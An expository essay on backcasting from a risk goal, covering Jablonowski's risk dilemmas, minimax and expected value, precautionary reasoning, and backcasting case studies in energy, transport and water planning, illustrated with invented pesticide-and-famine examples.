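# Backcasting from a Risk Goal: Planning in Reverse to Avoid Risk Dilemmas

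## Risk dilemmas and the idea of planning backwards

Backcasting from a risk goal is a method of planning for dangers that could end in catastrophe. Planners first set a risk goal, the level of risk that people are prepared to live with at some future date. They then work back from that date to the technical and institutional steps that have to begin now. Forecasting, by contrast, starts from present conditions and trends and estimates what will happen. In *Avoiding Risk Dilemmas Using Backcasting*, the risk manager Mark Jablonowski (2007) suggested planning backwards as a way out of risk dilemmas. He described these as "doomed if we do, doomed if we don't" choices, in which running a risk and avoiding it could both bring disaster.

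An invented case shows how such a trap closes. A country has sprayed its grain with one pesticide for thirty years. Its farmers have given up the crop rotations that used to keep pests down, and its population has grown on the larger harvests. This year biologists report signs that the pesticide is killing the soil organisms on which the grain depends. If they are right and the spraying goes on, the harvest will collapse. If the government bans the pesticide, pests may take the harvest instead. A pest-resistant variety of grain would let farmers stop spraying for the price of a slightly smaller yield, but breeding one takes ten years. On a scale where 100 stands for the loss of the food supply, the choices look like this:

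| Choice | What happens at worst | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spraying | The soil fails and the harvest collapses | 100 |
| Ban the pesticide now | Pests destroy the harvest | 100 |
| Switch to the resistant variety (possible only if breeding began ten years ago) | Yields fall a little | 5 |

Minimax is a rule for choosing when people know what could go wrong but not how likely it is. For each option, write down the largest loss it could lead to, then choose the option whose largest loss is smallest. If $L(a,s)$ is the loss from option $a$ when the world turns out to be in state $s$, the rule is

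$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s).$$

If the government can choose only between spraying and the ban, it compares 100 with 100 and has no reason to prefer either. Once the resistant variety is available, it compares 100, 100 and 5, and the resistant variety is clearly the best choice.

The example uses an exact tie for convenience. If the ban's worst case were 95, a government following minimax would choose the ban and still risk famine. The situation is a dilemma because every option still open could end in catastrophe, and the only option that could not depends on whether someone started the necessary work ten years ago.

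### From scarce probabilities to early alternatives

Jablonowski came to the problem from insurance. Renda-Tanali (2011), in *Review of Precautionary Risk Management*, describes him as a professional risk manager with nearly thirty years' experience as an underwriter and underwriting manager. Underwriters rely on averages. An insurer covering 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, can expect about ten fires and set its premiums to match. In articles and books between 2005 and 2013, Jablonowski developed an argument about the risks for which this approach does not work.

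In *Precaution in Context*, Jablonowski (2007) defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, one that destroys the entity exposed to it, finally and irreversibly, so that nobody gets a second chance to decide better. What counts as catastrophic therefore depends on the entity. A bankruptcy that ends a firm may barely affect the economy around it, and a regional disaster may be small on a world scale. He thinks the same reasoning applies at each of these scales, which is why a method that grew out of business risk could be extended to whole societies. By *Managing High-Stakes Risk* (2009), he had moved from corporate profits to collective planning against the risks of social and technological progress.

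The argument starts with the claim in *High-Risk Decisions When Probabilities Are Unknown (or Irrelevant)* (Jablonowski, 2005) that information about the probabilities of rare, high-impact events is scarce and may ultimately be useless as a guide to action. *The ABC's of High-Stakes Decisions* (Jablonowski, 2006) points out that this is because statistical methods depend on risks showing themselves within a fairly short time, and most significant risks do not. Thirty good harvests give the government in the example very little information about a collapse that might come once in several centuries.

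Other researchers agree that precise probabilities are lacking. The review *High Stakes Decision Making* gives this as the reason why even people who use formal decision analysis fail at such choices. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where the possible outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not. The article *'We simply do not know'* focuses on these cases, and mentions fears that artificial intelligence or climate change will lead to catastrophe.

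Jablonowski then argues that averages would give little comfort even if people had them. In *Risk Avoidance* (2007), a chapter of his book *Risk Dilemmas*, he writes, "In the long run, there is no long run." The insurer can lose ten houses a year indefinitely, but a country that loses its food supply does not get the good years that would have balanced the bad one.

If averages are no help, the decision has to rest on the worst case, and under minimax people should avoid anything that could be catastrophic. Jablonowski calls this precaution "all or nothing". Partial measures count for little, because halving the chance of a famine still leaves the largest loss in the table at 100, which is no improvement for someone who decides by the largest loss. He also recognises that the strictness that makes the rule a strong defence produces the dilemmas. People know outcomes only very imperfectly,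 so the rule has to apply widely to protect them, and the more widely it applies, the more often it will conflict with their other goals and with things they are already doing.

This is an unusual concession from an advocate of precaution, but he does not treat it as a reason to give up the rule. In *Finding Alternatives to Risk*, Jablonowski (2007) argues that these difficulties come from the way the world is, not from a defect in the criterion of avoidance. He faults the timing. According to the library description of his *Risk Dilemmas* (2007), the trouble lies in applying precaution to high-stakes risks that have "already become entrenched", and so "precaution must be applied on a precautionary basis". In the pesticide case, a ban in the first year of spraying would have cost almost nothing, while the same ban thirty years later could starve people.

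Jablonowski's remedy is what he calls preaction, which means acting before a risk has become hard to avoid. In practice this means alternatives assessment, which compares different ways to meet a need (here, grain that pests do not eat) instead of asking only how dangerous one of them is. In *Summary and Conclusion (of Sorts)* (2007), he wants this to happen early in "planning for progress" and says that effective precaution requires developing "risk-free alternatives". He cannot mean "risk-free" literally, because in another chapter of the same book, *Can We Avoid Risk Dilemmas?* (2007), he grants that nobody can reach zero risk and settles for a natural background level, the risk that would exist without the human activity in question. In his account, dilemmas begin when people accept more risk than that.

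His 2006 book already had a chapter on identifying alternatives. The 2007 article added backcasting as a way to organise the search. Energy and transport planners had used this method since the 1980s to start from a future they wanted and reason back to the present. Jablonowski (2009), in *Risk Planning on a Wider Scale*, uses it to look for feasible paths of safe progress that keep some flexibility against the unknown. He adds that such planning can succeed only on a wide scale, because the effects are widespread and people have to share the desire for the end state. For example, a single farmer who stops spraying does not save the country's soil or breed a new grain.

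Jablonowski (2009) argues in *Planning for a Safer Future* that if the search finds nothing, people should hold off further action until they work out how to proceed safely, so that the process "fails safe". Like the rest of the argument, this answer depends on timing. Holding off means keeping last year's harvest if farmers have not yet taken up the pesticide, but after thirty years it means the ban, which brings back the dilemma. The answer also assumes that people notice in time, yet Jablonowski (2009) concedes in *Where Are We Now?* that it may be difficult to tell how risky the world has become before it is too late.

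### Precaution about precaution

The philosopher Rupert Read reached a similar position from a different starting point. He defends the precautionary principle and quotes the version that ministers adopted in the Bergen Declaration of 1990, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against it. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he then adds what he calls a second-order principle, that people should act to reduce their future exposure to situations in which they would have to invoke the precautionary principle. If they follow this advice well, he expects the original principle to "wither away" to some extent, because fewer emergencies will call for it.

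Preaction fits that description, but Read's principle is broader. He accepts that some uncertainty will always remain, and he wants economies that can cope when things go wrong and have less at stake when they do. This gives the country with the pesticide an option besides the resistant variety. Storing two years of grain might reduce the worst case of a ban from 100 to, say, 20, even though it would not improve the soil or reduce the number of pests. Under minimax, the country would then choose the ban. Storing grain also takes less time than breeding a resistant variety, but a planner who looks only for substitutes could miss this option.

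Read also responds to the complaint that precaution paralyses because any action might carry some dire risk. Critics make a related point about regulation, that government intervention creates risks of its own. Read's example is a person who stays at home forever to avoid being run over. He argues that this person isn't being cautious, because lack of exercise and growing frailty are dire risks too, and precaution has to consider the whole situation. This is sensible, but it comes close to admitting that anyone who applies the principle honestly will normally face a risk dilemma. Read accepts that the risks in his example are partly calculable, but he denies that calculation can settle most decisions in life. He relies instead on rules of thumb, values and evidence that nobody can quantify. He does not offer a procedure for cases where both options look ruinous, which is where Jablonowski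 started.

### Does the worst case deserve so much weight?

Minimax leaves out how unlikely the worst case is. Suppose agronomists could estimate the probabilities in the pesticide decision after all (these figures are also invented). Continued spraying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the harvest, a ban has a 1 in 10 chance, and the resistant variety brings a certain loss of 5. An option's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.1 for spraying, 10 for the ban and 5 for the variety. Someone who minimises expected loss would therefore keep spraying, while someone who follows minimax would switch to the variety and accept a certain loss fifty times as large as the expected loss from spraying.

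If the resistant variety is again unavailable, a planner who uses expected value has no dilemma, because 0.1 is plainly better than 10. With these numbers, the dilemma came from the decision rule, which discarded the only information that distinguishes the two options. Jablonowski's claim that dilemmas reflect the world and not the criterion therefore holds only where that information is really missing, or where the chances of disaster are high for both options.

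*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* presents evidence of probability neglect, a failure to distinguish high-probability risks from low-probability ones when the outcome is frightening, and finds that it leads to damaging overreactions in private life and in politics. A rule that ignores probability on principle gives people a justification for this neglect. Stewart (2021), in *General Cautions about Precaution*, counts maximin (minimax in terms of gains instead of losses) among the conservative rules in the same family as the precautionary principle, and recounts a formal objection by Peterson from 2006 that precise versions of the principle contradict other norms of rational choice.

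Jablonowski replies that there is no long run over which the losses could average out. This has some force. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year, the country has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. Nobody there ever experiences the average loss of 0.1, because they have harvests every year until the collapse. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Michael Davis each defended a related prohibition on staking everything. Santa Clara University's *six approaches to making ethical decisions in cases of uncertainty and risk* calls it the Gambler's Principle: do not risk damage that would be ethically unacceptable if it occurred.

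But the reply is not enough to justify minimax. It removes only the justification for expected value that relies on averaging over many repetitions. Decision theorists have others, which derive the rule from consistency conditions on preferences among single gambles. The lack of a long run is also no reason to treat all small chances alike. If the yearly chance of collapse were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the country would have about a 99.9999 per cent chance of surviving the millennium. A strict follower of minimax would still use the figure of 100 in both cases, because the catastrophe would be just as final.

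In practice Jablonowski does not go that far. The rule he defends in *Risk Avoidance* is minimax with "suitable risk thresholds", and in *Can We Avoid Risk Dilemmas?* he defines the possibility of catastrophe by fuzzy acceptance criteria, or limits with blurred edges, rather than by absolute zero. This avoids absurd results, since a one-in-a-billion collapse can fall below the limit and be left out of the decision table. But placing a hazard above or below the threshold requires a rough judgement of how likely it is, and Jablonowski began by arguing that such information is scarce. His position is not contradictory, because a rough judgement is easier to make than a precise one, but it is much closer to his opponents' than the slogan about the long run suggests.

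Expected value also has implausible implications in extreme cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable properties. Reckless theories tell people to give up a safe benefit, however large, for a minute chance of a vastly larger one. Timid theories tell them to turn down a possible gain, however large, if pursuing it would make a bad outcome even slightly more likely. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Strict minimax is timid, and expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. So minimax's odd implications at very small probabilities are not enough by themselves to show that expected value is better.

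Lara Buchak takes a middle position in *Weighing the risks of climate change*, arguing for putting more weight on the worse possible consequences of a policy while still putting some on the better ones. She presents this as an alternative to the precautionary principle, one that gives similar advice in many cases but still takes account of the downsides of precaution. A simple weighting of this kind, used here only as an illustration, squares the chance of escaping the disaster before calculating the expected loss. If spraying has a 3 per cent chance of ending in famine, the ordinary expected loss is 3, less than the loss of 5 from choosing the resistant variety. Squaring the chance of escape lowers it from 0.97 to about 0.94, which raises the expected loss from spraying to 5.9, so the resistant variety becomes the better choice.

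By the same arithmetic, the case for early alternatives does not seem to depend on minimax. With famine at 100 and the variety at 5, a plain expected-value planner prefers the variety once the chance of famine under spraying passes 1 in 20. A planner using the squared weighting switches at about 1 in 40, and one who follows minimax with a threshold switches at that threshold. All three want the option in the table's third row to be available when the hazard is serious enough, but they disagree about how serious that is.

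None of these rules determines how many such rows to pay for. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, observes that there are virtually unlimited reasons to investigate and respond to existential risks, so each scenario seems to call for all available time, effort and resources. This problem is worse for preaction than for ordinary precaution, because preaction has to begin before the evidence is available. The grain breeders would have had to start ten years before the biologists reported anything, and by the same reasoning somebody should also have been working on substitutes for the fertiliser, the fuel and the seed supply.

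## How backcasting works and how it differs from forecasting

Planners who use backcasting fix one goal and look only for the steps that lead to it. This narrows their search, since no country can develop a substitute for everything that might prove dangerous. Energy analysts developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s because they distrusted the forecasts behind government plans for new power stations. Jablonowski applied it to risk dilemmas much later.

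In statistics, backcasting means estimating unknown past values, such as the rainfall of 1850, from data available today. Backcasting in planning also works backwards in time, but from the future to the present.

### From two energy paths to a planning method

In *Energy Strategy*, the physicist Amory Lovins (1976) compared two paths the United States could take over the next fifty years. For the first, he combined recent projections from federal agencies and the energy industry and extended them to 2025. These projections implied 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by 2000. On the second path, Americans would use energy far more efficiently and develop renewable sources, relying on some fossil-fuel technologies during the transition.

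Lovins objected that official forecasts of demand, even in 1972, had ignored both energy saving and the effect of prices. A government that accepts such a forecast builds power stations to fill the gap between forecast demand and present supply. He reported that if planners had assumed electricity use would grow by 5.5 per cent a year instead of 6.5, they could have saved about 18 per cent of an energy programme costing more than a trillion dollars over ten years. He also warned that the country had to choose soon, because commitments to the first path might close off the second. The farmers in the pesticide example lost their alternative in the same way, by giving up crop rotation.

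John Robinson, working in Canada, named the approach in *Energy backcasting* (1982). According to *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008), he turned Lovins's principles of looking backwards and exploring pathways into a defined framework. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) extended backcasting from energy to national problems of environment and development, over periods of 20 to 100 years.

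*Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) mentions the Apollo space programme as a case before backcasting in which a goal set the direction for technology. It also notes that Swedish researchers developed a somewhat different version of backcasting at about the same time as Lovins and Robinson.

*Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making* (Geurs and van Wee, 2004) summarises Dreborg's 1996 comparison of backcasting with forecasting. Forecasters start from dominant trends, work out which futures are likely and consider how people could adapt to them, whereas backcasters start from a social problem, describe futures in which people have solved it and work out what would have to happen first. Forecasters mostly use causal models, while backcasters also explain events by what people want and believe, which no causal model fully predicts. Geurs and van Wee conclude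 that people should judge backcasting mainly as a way of discovering ideas, and much less as a way of proving them. On that view, a good backcast gives planners a path worth investigating, but they still need other evidence that it will work.

### Three questions about the future

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to methods for studying the future, sorts studies by what their users need to know. Predictive studies deal with what will happen, explorative studies with what can happen, and normative studies with how people can reach a chosen target. Forecasting is predictive, while backcasting is normative.

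In the invented country that depends on a pesticide, the questions might be these:

- Predictive: how much grain will the country harvest in 2050 if farmers go on spraying?
- Explorative: what could happen to the food supply if the soil failed, or if neighbouring countries stopped exporting grain?
- Normative: how could the country bring the yearly chance of famine below 1 in 10,000 by 2050?

The last question is hard to separate from the other two because planners can only check a risk goal by making predictions. The government can decide for itself that it wants a chance below 1 in 10,000, but it can't tell whether a planned food system meets that goal until somebody has listed what could go wrong and estimated how likely each failure is.

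### Robinson's six steps

Backcasting has no single method, but many later versions resemble Robinson's outline. The table follows Geurs and van Wee's description.

| Step | What planners start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | A problem and a reason for studying it | The purpose, period, area and number of scenarios |
| 2. Goals, constraints and targets | The objectives | Concrete goals, with numbers where possible |
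| 3. Present system | Data on current production and consumption | A description of the system and the forces that drive it |
| 4. Outside variables | Conditions that the plan takes as given, such as population, economic growth and fuel prices | A set of background assumptions |
| 5. Scenario analysis | The results of the first four steps | Consistent descriptions of the final year and of points on the way |
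| 6. Impact analysis | The scenarios | Their social, economic and environmental effects, compared with the targets |

Geurs and van Wee used this outline to study Dutch transport, as part of a project by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The objective was to find out what environmentally sustainable transport would look like in 2030 and which policies could bring it about. For their targets, the researchers started from international guidelines on health and ecosystems. Pollution typically exceeded the critical levels by a factor of at least two to five. If a pollutant stands at $k$ times its critical level, emissions have to fall by a share of roughly

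$$1 - \frac{1}{k},$$

assuming that pollution falls in proportion to emissions. That means a cut of 50 per cent for a factor of two and 80 per cent for a factor of five. The project settled on cuts of 90 per cent in nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds from their 1990 levels, and 80 per cent in carbon dioxide for OECD countries.

In the third step, the researchers described current transport and how it would probably develop under existing policy. Private car traffic in the Netherlands grew by about 25 per cent between 1990 and 2000, despite government efforts to restrain it. In the fourth step, they assumed economic growth of 2 to 2.5 per cent a year and population growth of 14 per cent by 2030. They also assumed that other sectors and other OECD countries would make the same cuts. They then had to use scenario analysis to devise a transport system that met the targets under these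 assumptions.

The researchers left economic and social goals out of the targets and considered them only in the impact analysis. They contrasted their carbon dioxide target with the 6 per cent cut required under the Kyoto Protocol, which was already a compromise between environmental benefits and costs. This separation lets people planning from a risk goal see what safety requires before they negotiate over costs.

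Bargaining over the risk goal may still happen later, because planners revise the targets, the outside variables or the scenario when the impacts look unacceptable or the scenario contradicts itself. They need this freedom, since the parts of a first attempt will rarely fit together. But a government could also use it to keep loosening a risk goal until the plan became convenient, and still claim to have followed the method.

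Geurs and van Wee add a step between the fifth and the sixth, which lists the policies, institutions and changes in behaviour that a scenario requires. They also criticise Robinson's outline for including too little about the timing of events between the starting year and the target year. Replacing all the vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft in use takes at least 15 to 30 years. New infrastructure takes a long time to prepare, and changes in where people live and work affect traffic only slowly. A scenario may therefore describe a consistent transport system for 2030 that nobody can build by then. Finding the latest date each measure can start takes a separate calculation.

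The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research centre, changed the order of the steps for its study of how the United Kingdom could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 2050. Mander and colleagues first set this objective and then described the current energy system. Next they described energy demand in 2050, including outside variables such as population and economic growth, and defined a supply system that would meet it within the emissions limit. They then worked backwards from 2050 to plan the transition, and examined the consequences last. Damsø and colleagues find this order useful because planners set the general goal first but leave the details of future demand and supply until they know the present system.

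The same goal allowed very different futures. In 2002, the study's baseline year, Britain used energy equivalent to about 170 million tonnes of oil. The four final scenarios had it using 90, 130, 200 or 330 million tonnes a year by 2050. The lowest figure requires consumption to fall by about 1.3 per cent a year, while the highest allows it to rise by about 1.4 per cent a year. The highest-consumption scenario reaches the target through large-scale use of nuclear power and other changes in energy supply.

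Twenty invited people, mostly from organisations that deliver energy policy, then identified what would have to be in place for the transition by 2015 and 2030, the changes needed to get there, and the policies that might bring those changes about. The one day set aside for this was too short, so the project team had to complete the pathways itself.

People in backcasting workshops do not always reason backwards. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), treats reverse analysis as the method's defining feature. But Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, observe that people in some studies may sketch a route forwards from the present with the goal in mind. This seems harmless if the route is sound. It matters more whether the goal rules out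 steps that would otherwise have looked attractive.

### Planning Zealand's energy supply from 2050

The Danish region of Zealand, made up of 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark, is a good test of what such a goal adds to a forecast. Damsø and colleagues set the goal that by 2050 the region should use only renewable energy and supply itself from local resources. Their figures are in petajoules (1 PJ is about 278 million kilowatt-hours).

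| | PJ per year |
|---|---|
| Energy demand in 2008 | 96 |
| Forecast demand in 2050 without new savings | 187 |
| Possible demand in 2050 with savings and greater efficiency | 75 |
| Local renewable resources available in 2050 | 129 |

A planner who had only the forecast would look for a way to supply the region with another 91 PJ a year. The goal rules out most of the usual sources, including fossil fuels and imports. Damsø and colleagues excluded imported biomass in particular because growing it could change how people use land elsewhere. They also kept food production at its current level and limited bioenergy to what the region could regrow each year.

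Under these conditions, demand of 187 PJ would exceed local resources by 58 PJ. The region therefore could not reach the goal without savings, whereas in an ordinary supply plan savings are one option among several. Savings and efficiency could remove up to 112 PJ of the forecast demand, and the region would need at least 58 PJ of that, a little over half, to meet the rest from its own resources. In practice it would need more, because power stations and boilers lose some of the energy they convert.

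Damsø and colleagues next matched energy sources to uses. They assigned wind power to electricity, manure to biogas and household waste to incineration. They then distributed the more flexible sources, mainly bioenergy, to maximise overall efficiency, with exceptions where these would make the system more stable or adaptable. The resulting plan had a 41.6 PJ electricity surplus, mainly from onshore wind, which the region could supply to the neighbouring Capital Region.

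The region could have enough energy over the year and still have too little at a particular moment, because wind power fluctuates and electricity is difficult to store. Transport, heating and industry would also depend more on electricity, raising its total consumption by 122 per cent. Damsø and colleagues conclude that balancing the system would become the main challenge. Biomass, the only fuel left, would have to help with this while also supplying heat, industry and the vehicles that could not run on electricity. A forecast that demand will reach 187 PJ contains none of this information.

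The goal also affects what people should build now. Energy plants usually last 20 to 50 years and are hard to convert. A plant that opens in 2015 and runs for 40 years will still be operating in 2055, five years after the region is supposed to have given up fossil fuels. The plan therefore uses gas-fired plants that can later switch to gas made from biomass. A planner who only wanted to meet the next decade's demand would not need that ability to switch.

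Some of these findings did not require backward reasoning, since anyone with the demand forecast and a list of local resources could have subtracted 129 from 187. But without the goal, planners would have had little reason to draw up the list, and they could have closed the gap with imports. Working backwards probably contributes most to the choice of plants, because it gives planners a reason to reject a cheap investment that works well today but would later prevent them from reaching the goal. Damsø and colleagues concede that turning a plan for 2050 into concrete action in the next few years is still not easy.

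Zealand's goal is a type of energy supply, which planners can measure in petajoules, not a probability of harm. Damsø and colleagues link the goal to harm only by noting that the cut in emissions is consistent with the recommendations of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. If Zealand fully met its goal while other regions kept burning coal, the risk of severe climate change would hardly fall.

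British climate policy shows how a target can fail to reflect the risk behind it. The 60 per cent target represented the country's fair share of an effort to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at around 550 parts per million, which many people then thought would be enough to avoid dangerous climate change. But as Mander and colleagues point out, the calculation left out emissions from international aviation and shipping, so the country could have met its target without doing its share. The Tyndall researchers therefore included both sectors in their own 60 per cent target.

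### How much prediction a backcast still needs

Robinson subtitled his 1990 article "A recipe for people who hate to predict", and there are good reasons to dislike long-range forecasts. Damsø and colleagues argue that forecasts necessarily rely on past trends, which gives them a conservative bias and makes them a poor guide for a system that is supposed to break with those trends. They add that people tend to forget a model's simplifications once it has produced a figure. Wilson and colleagues give a more basic reason, which is that people can decide to bring about a future other than the most likely one, so a forecast of the most likely future may leave out what policymakers are trying to decide.

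Yet the Zealand plan contains predictions at almost every stage. The estimate that the region must save at least 58 PJ comes from the demand forecast. If demand without savings reached only 150 PJ, the minimum would be 21 PJ. The 75 PJ figure depends on how well efficiency measures will work, and the 129 PJ figure depends partly on farmers growing more food per hectare, which would free land for energy crops. The Dutch transport study relied on a forecast of traffic under existing policy, and Mander and colleagues describe their method as a combination of backcasting and forecasting.

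The backward steps are predictions as well. Suppose the country with the pesticide wants its resistant grain in the fields by 2050 and concludes that breeding must begin by 2040. This assumes that ten years of breeding will produce the grain. More generally, let $M_1, M_2, \ldots, M_n$ be the milestones on the way to a goal, with $M_0$ as the present and $M_n$ as the goal, and let $a_k$ be the action that should lead from one milestone to the next. If the plan needs every milestone, and the chance of reaching each one depends only on the milestone before it and the action taken, the chance that the whole plan works is

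$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} P(M_k \mid M_{k-1}, a_k).$$

If a plan has five steps that each have a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 59 per cent chance of working. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 35 per cent. A plan can therefore look convincing at every step and still probably fail.

This matters especially for a risk goal. Suppose the five-step plan would reduce the yearly chance of famine to 1 in 10,000 if it worked, and would leave it at 1 in 1,000 if it failed. Seen from today, the chance of famine in the target year is then

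$$0.59 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.41 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}100}.$$

That is nearly five times the country's goal, even though the plan ends exactly at that goal. Almost all the remaining danger comes from the possibility that the plan fails, which alone contributes about 1 in 2,400. A more ambitious end-point therefore could not bring the overall figure down to 1 in 10,000 by itself. The planners would also have to make failure rarer or less dangerous. For example, a plan with a 95 per cent chance of working and an end-point of 1 in 20,000 would just meet the goal.

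Backcasting does remove the need for planners to forecast their own choices. A government that can set standards for new buildings, for example, can predict the effects of several possible standards and choose one. This is an advantage over the forecasts that Lovins criticised, which treated future energy demand as given even though governments could influence it.

The size of the advantage depends on how much the planners control. Zealand's regional government has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so most of the actions in the plan would fall to municipalities, utilities and state agencies, which may not take them. Regional planners therefore still have to predict decisions that a utility's managers could make themselves. The Dutch researchers were in a similar position when they assumed that other OECD countries would make equal cuts.

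Researchers have paid too little attention to these uncertainties. Wilson and colleagues, who compare backcasting with formal decision analysis, note that uncertainty is the reason for using backcasting but that the method does not address it. Duygan, Binder and Meylan (2025) find that most applications lack formal tools, which raises doubts about their rigour and makes it hard to trace how researchers reached their conclusions. They propose adding several methods, including cross-impact balance analysis, in which researchers record how each development would help or hinder the others. Planners could use this to find steps that work separately but hinder each other, though the analysis alone would not show how likely each step is to succeed.

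### One goal in several futures

Planners who do not trust a single forecast of outside conditions can plan for the same goal several times, each time assuming a different future. They first use explorative methods to describe conditions they can't control, and then work backwards from the goal within each description. A step is robust if it helps in all of them. If $A_s$ is the set of steps that help to reach the goal in future $s$, the robust steps are

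$$R = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \cdots \cap A_m.$$

The country with the pesticide might face open trade in one future and closed borders in another. Importing grain while farmers change their methods works only if trade is open. Breeding a resistant variety and storing grain help in both futures, so the country can start on them without knowing which future it will get.

Kok, van Vliet and colleagues (2011), in *Combining participative backcasting and exploratory scenario development*, applied this to the future of Europe's fresh water. People from government, business, science and non-governmental organisations helped write four stories about Europe up to 2050. In one, free markets dominate. In another, a series of crises leads Europe to close its borders. The third relies on policy coordinated by the European Union, and the fourth on a gradual move to local sustainability. At a later three-day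 workshop, four groups each took one story as fixed and worked backwards from the same goal of managing, supplying and using water sustainably. They listed obstacles and opportunities, then milestones, then the actions needed to reach them.

The groups produced 243 items, from which the researchers identified 15 elements that appeared robust across the four futures. These included water pricing and other economic instruments, changes in farm policy, and campaigns to raise awareness. The researchers had expected fewer than 15, but the number makes the result look stronger than it is. The list includes lack of money and weak governance, which are obstacles, and the effects of climate change, which the groups counted as an opportunity because disasters might prompt reform. The researchers looked for robust elements in three ways, and only awareness-raising turned up in all three.

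Of the 13 stakeholders who filled in a questionnaire, 85 per cent were satisfied with the four stories but only 54 per cent with the robust strategies, which some found too general. Kok and colleagues agree that their list of strategies is far from usable policy advice. The groups had usually said when something should happen, but much less often who should do it or how. Every plan includes investment in technology, for example, but each group had a different kind in mind.

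The researchers blame the short time available, which probably explains part of this. But the formula suggests a more fundamental reason. Each future added to the list can only shrink the set $R$ or leave it unchanged. If the futures differ greatly, few specific measures will work in all of them, and planners can keep the list of measures long only by describing them vaguely. For example, "invest in technology" would remain in $R$, but "build desalination plants in southern Spain by 2030" would not.

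The groups also changed the goal. Each wanted sustainable water "as far as possible" once it had secured something else, such as economic interests in the free-market story or people's security in the one with closed borders. This was realistic, because people in those futures would have other priorities. But if a government could relax a risk goal, such as a limit on the chance of famine, whenever it had more urgent concerns, the plan would offer the least protection in the futures where the country may need it most. A planner working from a risk goal would have to keep the limit fixed and accept that in some futures no available path meets it.

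Where no specific measure works everywhere, planners can choose first steps they can reverse. Damsø and colleagues distinguish a decision, which commits resources, from a plan, which describes later decisions and can change as people learn more. In Zealand, they suggest starting with hybrid cars, which encourage building electric infrastructure but keep liquid fuels available. They also suggest building small heating networks first and connecting them into larger ones later if this proves worthwhile. Such steps may cost more than going directly to the final system, but they let planners change course.

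Reversible steps help only if planners find out in time that they should change course. Kok and colleagues mention a proposal to supplement explorative scenarios with signposts that people can monitor to see which future they seem to be heading for. With water or energy, a late signal mostly means wasted investment. The country with the pesticide got its signal, the biologists' report on the soil, only after thirty years of spraying, when a new variety of grain was still ten years away.

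## Choosing the level of risk to aim for

In the examples so far, the country with the pesticide wants its yearly chance of famine below 1 in 10,000 by 2050. This is enough for an illustrative calculation, but a government could not yet plan from it. If grain ran out in one province only, officials could argue about whether that was a famine at all. Planners have to settle five things before they start working backwards (the answers here are invented):

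| What planners have to settle | Possible answer | What may happen if they leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | Harvest and stores together cover less than 80 per cent of the food people need | Officials call a famine a shortage |
| Who might suffer it | The people of any province | A good national average hides a starving region |
| The period | Each calendar year | Some people read the figure as a chance per year, others as a chance per generation |
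| The date | Every year from 2050 | Nobody has to begin |
| How to judge compliance | An independent panel publishes its mean estimate every five years | The ministry that wrote the plan marks its own work |

Compliance is the hardest of these to settle. Nobody can check a chance of 1 in 10,000 by counting famines, so the panel has to rely on estimates, and its choice of estimate can decide the result. Suppose its members think there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that a plant disease they know little about makes it 1 in 500. The most likely figure easily meets the goal. The mean does not:

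$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{500} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}800}.$$

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, faced the same choice in the 1980s. It chose mean estimates but also wanted its staff to understand the main uncertainties behind them, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. This seems right for catastrophic risks, because much of the danger may lie in possibilities that the panel considers unlikely.

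### Natural background risk and degrees of acceptance

The goal in the table is precise but could still be wrong, and the table gives no reason for choosing 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Jablonowski would base the choice on his natural background level, which he describes as "consistent with perpetuation of life on earth", with people living at subsistence level or better. He thinks this level is the best they can hope for.

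He treats closeness to this level as a matter of degree. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, so "the room is warm" might be 0.6 true at 18 degrees. In *Implications of Fuzziness for the Practical Management of High-Stakes Risks*, Jablonowski (2010) argues that technological and social change is so complex that people can know only approximately how it affects high-stakes risks. Fuzziness gives them a formal way to express this imprecision.

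An invented scale shows how such a criterion could work. Let $\mu(p)$ be the degree to which people accept a yearly chance $p$ of catastrophe. They fully accept 1 in a million, do not accept 1 in 10,000 at all, and in between the degree changes evenly with each tenfold change in risk:

$$\mu(p) = \frac{-4 - \log_{10} p}{2} \qquad \text{for } 10^{-6} \le p \le 10^{-4}.$$

A chance of 1 in 100,000 is therefore acceptable to degree 0.5. This means that the risk lies halfway between a level everyone would accept and one nobody would, not that there is a 50 per cent probability that it is acceptable. The country's present goal of 1 in 10,000 scores zero on this scale.

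The scale avoids a problem with sharp limits. With a limit of exactly 1 in 100,000, a government would approve a food system with an estimated risk of 0.9 in 100,000 and reject another at 1.1 in 100,000, although no estimate of famine risk is good enough to tell them apart. On the scale, the two systems score 0.52 and 0.48, and these close scores better reflect what is known about their risks.

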